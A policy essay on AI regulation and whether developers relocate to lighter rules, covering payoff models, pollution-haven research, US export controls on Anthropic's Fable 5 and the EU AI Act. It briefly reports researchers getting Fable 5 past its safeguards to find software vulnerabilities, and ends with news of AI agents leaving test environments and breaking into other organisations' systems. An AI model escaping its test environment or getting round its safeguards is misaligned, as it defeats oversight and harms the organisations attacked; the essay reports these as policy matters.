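A larger danger can also make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose a development speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Once the more advanced company passes a safety threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows as that company moves further past the threshold, but at a slowing rate. When the companies are equally capable, both pause if they are only a little above the threshold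 and race if they are far above it. Faster safety research, a higher risk of disaster and more patience all favour slowing down.

The model is about companies, but the same reasoning changes the game between governments. If the danger is worse than assumed in the table where companies can move, we can represent this by subtracting 2 from both payoffs whenever at least one country is lax, because one lax country is enough to expose everybody.

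| Companies can move, greater shared danger | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers strict rules if B is strict, because 3 is better than 2, but still prefers lax rules if B is lax, because 0 is better than −1. Both countries can therefore settle on strict rules if each is confident that the other will too. Under the original payoffs, even complete confidence would not have helped, because each country gained by going lax whatever the other did.

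If harm from AI crosses borders and governments take it seriously, they have less reason to race to weaken their rules than the usual argument suggests. But a government that underestimates the danger, or expects most of the harm to fall on other countries, would behave as though it were still in the prisoner's dilemma.

### A game in three steps

Neither payoff table lets a government pursue a company that has left. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a longer game in which it can. They begin with a single country:

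1. The government decides whether to regulate conduct within its own borders, where enforcement is cheapest.
2. Companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rules. Evasion here means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one.
3. The government tolerates the evasion or strengthens its rules, for instance by extending them to conduct abroad.

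Companies can easily avoid a country's rules on digital services because they can supply those services from abroad. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and so avoided copyright liability in Europe for the scanning. But governments can respond by changing the law. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. It lets American authorities with a warrant or subpoena demand data from US companies wherever the companies store it.

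Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion "relatively rare" even among digital businesses, partly because companies can anticipate this third step. A company gains little by spending billions to escape a law that may end up applying to it anyway.

The paper then allows for competition between countries. A company that profits from lighter rules can share some of the gains with its new host, which then has a reason to keep its rules light. The paper cites Ireland, where well-paid technology jobs and rising exports encouraged low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched the incentives. The example works better for tax than for privacy regulation. Governments can also do the opposite and use regulation to keep foreign companies out and favour their own.

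The single-country game and the global game have four possible outcomes each.

| Game | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Local | No regulation | The government sees little harm, serves the industry's interests, or thinks enforcement would cost too much |
| Local | Compliance | Companies adapt their products to the country's rules |
| Local | Partial evasion | Some companies comply and others escape, and the government puts up with it |
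| Local | Withdrawal | Companies leave the market |
| Global | Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion |
| Global | Harmonisation | Governments align their rules by treaty, mutual recognition or joint rulemaking |
| Global | Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one large market's strict rules worldwide (the "Brussels effect") |
| Global | Fragmentation | Countries insist on separate regimes, so companies build separate products or abandon markets |

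The model has no numbers, so a government cannot use it to estimate how likely each outcome is. The paper does forecast what it calls strategic fragmentation, in which governments insist on their own rules where they care most, such as over computing infrastructure and training data, and co-operate where common rules bring real economic benefits. Groups of allies might harmonise their rules with one another. Under this forecast, a single global regime or a worldwide spread of European AI rules is unlikely in the short to medium term.

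As evidence, Lancieri and colleagues pointed to President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the Biden administration's AI safety measures. They thought companies might take it as an invitation to move to the United States. They most feared that governments would harmonise around the weak rules that companies wanted.

The forecast has held up fairly well, since the EU, Britain and the United States still had very different rules in 2026. But a government that sees AI as a matter of national security may want to attract developers and still treat them strictly once they arrive, as the American export controls on Anthropic's models showed.

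### Whether governments lose as much as they fear

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri argues that governments are giving up safety rules for an advantage that hardly exists. He disputes the three assumptions behind the case for deregulation: that a country can turn a short period of faster development into a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more security than a lightly regulated race takes away.

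The point about lasting leads is probably the most persuasive. On Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap of only months that Britain's AI Security Institute found in cyber skills also suggests that leads don't last. If rivals catch up this quickly, a government gains less from hosting the leader, and the 4 in the first payoff table is too high. The government may still want the jobs and tax revenue, which do not depend on being first.

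Abiri's evidence on delay is more mixed. After Congress reformed American drug regulation, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, which shows that a regulator with clear procedures and enough resources can work much faster. But ten months would still be very long in frontier AI, longer than the cyber gap that the British institute measured. Abiri also mentions that Baidu held back its Ernie chatbot for about six months during a compulsory Chinese security assessment. This shows that China regulates AI too, which is Abiri's point, but also that regulation can slow a developer down.

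IBM reported that adopting common standards for tracking data cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 per cent. This suggests that some compliance work pays for itself, though a company's account of its own data programme is not strong evidence about compulsory safety tests. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do real damage, citing research that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share.

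Abiri makes a good case that a country loses less by regulating well than the industry claims, but this does not fully answer the worry about relocation. A rule that does little harm to the country as a whole can still burden one company heavily, giving it a reason to move or threaten to move. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to places with minimal oversight. If ministers believe such warnings, they may weaken their rules even when the warnings are wrong.

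### What polluting industries did

Economists have spent decades studying a similar fear about factories. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push polluting production into countries with weaker ones.

Abiri gives environmental regulation as an example of rules that can prompt enough innovation to more than cover their costs. But *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review that Abiri cites, found that although regulation does prompt innovation in clean technology, the benefits do not seem large enough to outweigh the costs for regulated companies. It also found that regulation can harm trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where companies put their plants, particularly in polluting and energy-intensive sectors. These effects were small compared with general trends in production.

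OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* gives an idea of how much regulation affects investment abroad. It summarises research on 3,364 listed manufacturers in 24 countries between 1995 and 2008. The researchers used energy prices as a proxy for environmental policy because most climate rules make energy more expensive. When a company's domestic energy prices rose by 1 per cent relative to those in China, its foreign assets grew by about 0.5 per cent. The researchers estimated that a carbon tax of $55 a tonne in developed countries would raise the foreign share of companies' assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27 per cent.

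Companies invested more abroad when relative energy prices rose, but the study found no clear movement back when prices fell. If AI companies behave similarly, a government that drives them away with a badly designed rule may not get them back by repealing it.

A study by Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues found a larger shift. It tracked the carbon dioxide emissions of 1,970 large companies, country by country, from 2008 to 2015. According to Ohio State University, companies from countries with stricter policies did more of their polluting abroad. Moving from a policy score like China's to one like Germany's was associated with roughly four times as much foreign pollution relative to pollution at home. It was also associated with 44 per cent lower global emissions, so companies had not moved all of their pollution abroad. Strict rules at home mattered more than weak rules elsewhere, so a government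 like Milei's may struggle to attract companies that are content with the rules at home.

Both studies measure where companies invest and pollute, not how many closed a site and reopened it abroad, so they cannot show how often companies relocate. Research on trade has the same limitation. *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?* (Karlsson, 2025) examined trade among 31 countries between 1990 and 2006 and found that strict policy reduced exports of pollution-intensive goods, but only in a fairly small group of industries. In earlier research, transport costs, raw materials, labour and access to customers usually mattered much more than environmental rules.

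AI companies might relocate more readily than factories. ProMarket's *Concerns about green regulation pushing industry to pollution havens may be overstated* (2026), a summary of research by Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor, notes that economists consider technology and financial companies "footloose", whereas steel and cement plants depend on local infrastructure. A frontier developer is only partly footloose, because it can send a model abroad in minutes but not a data centre. Saleem and Gozgor add that companies facing strict rules may delay investment or produce less at home without relocating, effects that a count of departures would miss.

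The findings on pollution are less reassuring for AI because a single dangerous model can do enormous harm. A strict country that pushes some carbon emissions abroad can still reduce the total. If nine AI developers stayed under strict rules and a tenth moved somewhere lax, an economist would call the relocation effect small, but the tenth could still release the model that the rules were meant to stop.

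## Whether a leading AI company can move abroad

The payback calculation assumed that a developer can leave if it is willing to pay for the move, but its home government may not let it. Redwood Research has argued, in an essay Anders Woodruff published in February 2026, that the US government could block a departure and probably would.

Woodruff considers a company that wants to put itself entirely beyond the US government's reach, perhaps because officials are using their power against it or because federal rules have become too strict. Moving the headquarters to Zurich while renting data centres in Texas would not achieve this, because the US government could still give orders to the data centres' owners. The company would also have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, above all its model weights.

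### How the president could stop it

AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department uses to control exports of sensitive goods and technology from the United States. Taking a controlled item abroad counts as an export even if its owner keeps it, so the government could require a developer to get permission before moving its own chips overseas. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress. A developer could hardly move its chips in secret either. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, according to Woodruff, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions out of large data centres that the government can easily watch.

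Woodruff argues that the president could stop money and weights from leaving mainly by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Woodruff expects the loss of frontier AI to another country to count as such a threat. A company that moves will almost certainly have to deal with a foreign landlord, bank or government, which gives the president a transaction to block even if no chips leave. A court ruled against President Trump's tariffs under the same act, but Woodruff thinks this makes little difference because a freeze is a prohibition rather than a tax. Executives who defied either law could go to prison.

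A company that abandoned everything it had in America and started again abroad would need new chips, and the US government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software if they supplied any. It would also need a bank, but any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn it away, so even paying salaries would be difficult. Employees could leave, but Woodruff doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with the developers that stayed. If the company smuggled out its weights, people would notice that a very capable model had appeared without a long training run.

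There are signs that the US government would be willing to use these powers. Woodruff compares a frontier developer leaving to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The White House had already called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in July 2025. Moving to an ally might not help, since the United States has put heavy pressure on allies before, for instance by using sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy. Blocking a departure is also much easier than nationalising a company, which would require Congress to agree.

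### Weak points in the argument

The government's power over chips is well established, but its power over model weights is less so. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the Biden administration briefly put weights on the export control list and that Trump rescinded the rule when he returned to office. The emergency powers act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information. But a president who wanted to stop a particular company could put weights back on the control list, so this argument would probably do little more than delay the government in court.

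Woodruff also assumes that frontier developers depend on computing power in the United States. This is probably true, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have put almost all of their AI data centres there, but Woodruff found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is. A developer with half of its chips in the Gulf would lose far less by abandoning the American half. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the government has since withdrawn that rule.

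A developer could reach that position gradually. Woodruff replies that even a gradual departure would provoke a backlash and leave the company tied to American banks and cloud providers. He distinguishes this from chip exports, which the Trump administration has treated leniently, because exports earn money for American companies and make other countries rely on them. But each new data centre abroad would look like an ordinary export of American technology. Officials might recognise the departure only after approving its steps for several years.

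Woodruff's argument is strongest for a company that leaves completely, which is the least likely kind of move. It barely applies to a developer that moves only its training runs to escape a rule, because that developer keeps its headquarters, its bank accounts and the president's goodwill. This is the argument's more serious limitation for safety rules.

The industry can also shift abroad when researchers leave to start new companies. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and neither the American nor the British government stopped them. A new company starts well behind the leaders and has to raise its own money, so an existing frontier developer can't avoid strict rules this way. Over ten years, however, strict rules in one country could influence where people start the next generation of companies.

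Finally, a president might be glad to see an AI company leave, but a government can distrust a company as a supplier and still consider its technology too valuable to lose. By June 2026, relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were so bad that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building—forever". At the same time, the administration was keeping Anthropic's best models away from foreigners.

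### The export controls of June 2026

The dispute involving Anthropic in June 2026 gives some idea of how the US government would use these powers, although the company was not trying to leave the country. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

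The government learned of Amazon's report and contacted the company. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials including the treasury and commerce secretaries. According to David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

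Anthropic received the export-control directive in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The directive barred foreign users, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans.

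Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The legal basis was uncertain because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law covered it. Anthropic complied and negotiated.

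The company also disputed the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in that result. But if the tests were right, the government had withdrawn a widely used product over something that anyone could already do with older models.

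According to people interviewed for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, while Amodei stayed away to reduce friction. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

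In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and co-operate on procedures for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports Lutnick's warning that the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of voluntary work, but Anthropic now knew what could happen if it refused.

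The government could hurt Anthropic so badly where it was that it had no need to prevent the company from leaving. Foreign employees are crucial to building Anthropic's models, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that keeping the controls would have been like telling the company to stop developing new models. Anthropic had also just filed to go public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the risk that the government could turn off its models at any time might have deterred investors. Other developers noticed, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to, without an order like the one Anthropic received.

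Using this power also has drawbacks for the government. Rozenshtein thought a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa warned that with export controls "you encourage the development of alternative suppliers". Foreign customers who fear losing American models will look for others, including Chinese ones. If the government used such controls often, it might keep developers in the country but reduce some of the business that makes them valuable to it.

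### Austria's offer to Anthropic

European politicians saw the ban as a threat to their own countries. The European Commission said on 14 June that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Later that month, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Austria suggested that the EU try to host Anthropic.

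Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, to propose that Europe host Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) quotes his offer of "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit this company". Pröll did not say how the EU could do this and admitted that people would doubt it was possible.

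To move to Europe, Anthropic would have had to take its existing weights out of the United States at a time when the US government was stopping even the company's foreign employees from using them. Europe would also have had to supply an enormous amount of computing power. AI Frontiers reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget. European data centres face high energy costs and slow planning decisions, and the EU had scaled down its plans for large AI computing sites.

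Pröll was not offering weaker rules, since the European Commission was about to gain its own power to have models withdrawn. But the EU AI Act specifies who can order a withdrawal and under which articles, whereas Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening with little explanation. In its June statement, the company said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. A developer that moved to Europe for this reason would not be jurisdiction shopping, because it would be looking for predictable rules and might well accept stricter ones to get them.

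Nothing suggests that Anthropic seriously considered the idea. The company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, and the US government lifted the controls two days after the report. The offer is better evidence of what an Austrian minister thought might attract a developer than of what would actually attract one.

Britain had a more realistic plan. In April, after Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, British officials drew up proposals for the company to expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as in the United States, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. Neither step would have freed Anthropic from US export controls, but Britain could have gained jobs, tax revenue and perhaps more influence over the company without asking it to leave America.

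### Manus leaves China

The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports, did move abroad. The start-up, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus was much easier to move than a frontier developer because it had built its product largely on other companies' models and had no huge training clusters to relocate.

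Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for about $2 billion. On 8 January 2026 a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the government would examine the deal, as Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports. In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). Although Manus was by then a Singaporean company with an American owner, China's main economic planning agency prohibited foreign investment in it on 27 April and ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

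In June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus announced in August that it would become independent again. By early September it was operating under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

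China had power over Manus's founders, so it did not need export controls on chips. Woodruff treats people as the hardest thing for the US government to hold, and American law would make it difficult to keep an executive in the country who had committed no crime. An authoritarian government can do this more easily. It can also act after a company has left. Nobody stopped Manus from moving in 2025, and Beijing acted only once an American company had bought it. A company may therefore still be within its home government's reach several months after moving abroad, particularly if its founders visit home.

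Manus probably did not move to Singapore for weak safety rules. American investors had put money into the company in 2025, and US rules restricted American investment in Chinese AI, so it had a financial reason to stop being Chinese. If that was the motive, Manus moved to avoid an American rule about nationality. The case provides little evidence about whether safety regulation drives companies away. It does show that a second powerful government will act beyond its borders to keep an AI company, even one that does not build frontier models.

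### Threats to leave

Woodruff concludes that if frontier developers can't leave the United States, they should not be able to bargain with the federal government by threatening to leave, and adds that companies have tried this before. But the companies' best-known warnings were aimed at the EU and California, neither of which can use American export controls to make a developer stay.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He worried that the draft law would treat large general-purpose models as high-risk. Thierry Breton, then the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Two days after his remarks, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It announced an office in Dublin later that year.

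Altman was threatening to stop serving customers in the EU. OpenAI had few staff there at the time and would not have had to move any development. The threat was short-lived, and the EU adopted duties for general-purpose models in 2024. The final law did not automatically class these models as high-risk, as OpenAI had wanted, but the company had been lobbying for this since 2022, before Altman's threat. European companies and governments also wanted lighter rules, so it is hard to tell whether his remarks made any difference.

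In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned the California state senator Scott Wiener in a letter that Wiener's frontier safety bill, S.B. 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. California is more exposed to this risk than the United States as a whole, because a developer can move from San Francisco to Austin without exporting anything or needing visas for its staff.

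Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how risky their uses were. But his veto message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly aware of what the state could lose. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which is much less demanding. No frontier developer is known to have left California because of either bill. This is only weak evidence that companies were bluffing in 2024, because the bill they had warned about never became law.

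In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if state officials blocked the company's restructuring plan, which depended partly on charity law. OpenAI said it had no plans to move. The state's attorney general allowed a revised restructuring the following month, and Altman said he had promised not to threaten to leave.

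Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has moved companies out of California. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas. He blamed a new state law that governs what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity. A month later he publicly supported S.B. 1047. Executives do sometimes act on threats to leave, for reasons that a legislator writing safety rules could not predict or do much about.

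Wiener replied to OpenAI that leaving California would achieve nothing. His bill applied to any company that did business in the state, wherever it was based, so a developer in Texas would have had the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. He added that the technology industry had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, and that the exodus had never happened.

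## Rules tied to sales, and products withheld from strict markets

Wiener's reply to OpenAI applies to any market-access rule. A company that moves abroad keeps the same duties as long as it sells in the place it left.

Such a rule also weakens a common complaint about foreign competition. If EU law makes a French developer spend $300 million testing each model, a rival in Buenos Aires must run the same tests to sell in Paris, so the French company is at no disadvantage in its home market.

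A company can still give up its customers in the strict territory. It may also ignore the rule, and a government will struggle to punish a seller that has no office, bank account or large business customers within its reach.

### Which developers the EU AI Act covers

The European Commission says the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Its *General FAQ* defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, for instance through a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection that lets customers' own software use the model). A developer based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU before doing so.

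A developer's duties depend largely on how many floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, it used to train the model. A model trained with more than 10^23 operations normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

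At 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category. The developer then has four more duties:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
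- track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. The developer may argue that the model is not especially capable, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Developers of open-weight models can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

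These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission's reading of the Act is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. But training in another country does not change the operation count, so developers gain nothing on this point by choosing a different location.

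### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published the Code of Practice for these models in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign must show that its own methods are adequate.

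The Commission released a first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began.

| Developer | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |

No Chinese developer was on that list. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to other parts, especially those on copyright.

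Refusing to sign does not release a company from the Act, so Meta gave up a convenient way to prove compliance without avoiding any duties. It also gave up some leniency, because the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. xAI's decision to accept the safety chapter is more informative, because xAI would probably have rejected that chapter first if safety testing were the part of European law that developers found hardest to bear. Most frontier developers already had safety frameworks, so the chapter added less to what they were already doing.

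### Access, withdrawal and fines

The Act gives the European Commission its enforcement powers, which have been in force since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, sets out the details.

Under this regulation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. British and American evaluators have to negotiate for such access. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must first check their ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

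Lawyers disagree about how far the power over sales goes. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and could do no more than impose fines. But under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market because of an apparent breach, before it opens formal proceedings. Scannell is right that a developer could refuse, and a fine would then be the main penalty. He also pointed out that a restriction might achieve little if the model stayed available on the internet, which is a serious problem for open-weight models but much less so for a closed model that businesses pay for by invoice.

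The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with worldwide sales of $50 billion a year would therefore face a fine of at most $1.5 billion. If it ignored EU duties that would cost $900 million a year to meet, and the Commission took two years to catch it, it would have saved $1.8 billion. The Commission could fine it again, but the developer would probably worry more about losing the right to sell in Europe.

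The Commission also needs enough people to use these powers. The Next Web reports that the enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world. Reading replies from that many companies with large legal departments is a lot of work for 36 people, even before they test any models.

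### When companies apply European rules everywhere

Companies sometimes adopt EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that it happens only when the EU market is too valuable to give up, the EU is willing and able to enforce strict rules, the customers it protects cannot move elsewhere, and companies find it impractical to make a separate European version.

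Apple's responses to two EU laws show the last condition holding in one case and failing in the other. The EU required phones sold there to use a common charging port, and Apple changed the port on new iPhones worldwide because making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, in 2024, it allowed them only for users in the EU, which it could do because software can check where a customer is.

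Some parts of a frontier model are easier to vary by market than others. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, so whatever a developer does during training affects customers everywhere. Test results also apply in every market. If a developer learns that its model can help make a biological weapon, the same is true of the model it sells in Brazil. Filters, data handling and individual features are easier to vary. For example, a developer could block certain cybersecurity requests from European users and allow them elsewhere.

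Europeans would be content with such an arrangement for most products, because a phone sold in Brazil with a different charger does them no harm. But an attacker in Brazil could use the unfiltered model against a hospital in Lyon. The EU's rules on sales therefore protect Europeans from a dangerous frontier model only if the developer applies the safeguards worldwide, or if the duty to test leads the developer to fix the problem in the model itself.

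The Act formally covers open-weight models from developers outside Europe, since offering a download in the EU counts as placing a model on the market, but it is harder to enforce against them. A Chinese company that earns its money at home and gives its weights away has little in Europe for the Commission to fine. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Europe uses open models, mostly American and Chinese, but has very little influence over them. It adds that Chinese laboratories have produced near-frontier models at a fraction of American computing costs, with weaker safeguards.

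### Models that stay inside the company

A developer in San Francisco could train a model, use it for its own research and never offer it to anyone in Europe. Most of the Act's duties would then never begin, because the model would not be placed on the EU market. This matters because companies often keep their best models internal for a while. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) also cites a 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that developers' internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

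The law is unclear about how wide the gap is. The Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer whose customer service in Dublin runs on an unreleased model would probably be covered. It is less clear whether using a model to help write the code for the next commercial model counts as "essential" to a product.

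Pistillo gives another argument for including internal use. The Act's rules on AI systems, meaning models combined with other software, apply when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". Under recital 97, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. A model is of little use for research until the developer connects it to code, data and computers, so almost any model that does serious internal work would already be part of a system and count as on the market.

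The argument depends on some link with the EU. The table applies the argument to a developer based in San Francisco, and only the first row is settled.

| What the developer does | Does the Act apply to the model? |
|---|---|
| Sells access to customers in Paris | Yes |
| Lets its staff in Dublin use an unreleased model for product work | Probably, on Pistillo's reading |
| Uses the model only in San Francisco, but sends the results to colleagues in Dublin | Arguably, because people in the EU use the model's output |
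| Uses the model only in San Francisco and sends nothing to the EU | Probably not |

A developer that wanted to avoid the Act could therefore keep its most capable model away from its European offices. This form of jurisdiction shopping would only require changing a few hundred employees' permissions. It would annoy the staff in Dublin, and a company with a large research team in Europe would lose some of that team's output, but these drawbacks would be trivial compared with the cost of moving a data centre.

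Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly, by analogy with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats product development separately. On this reading, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps to improve a company's next product would not.

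The comparison is useful for considering purpose but less useful for considering scale. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is also scientific research, despite its size. A developer could likewise describe a huge model as scientific research if it used the model only to study how AI systems learn, even if the findings went into its next product a year later.

If the developer goes on to release the model in Europe, the gap is narrower. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to describing how they have used the model internally. But they have to describe internal use only for models that the Act covers. If a developer never releases a model, the Commission may not know that it exists unless an employee reports it. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for such reports from people who work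 with developers.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have given the Commission an early reason to test these limits. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies after their AI agents left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

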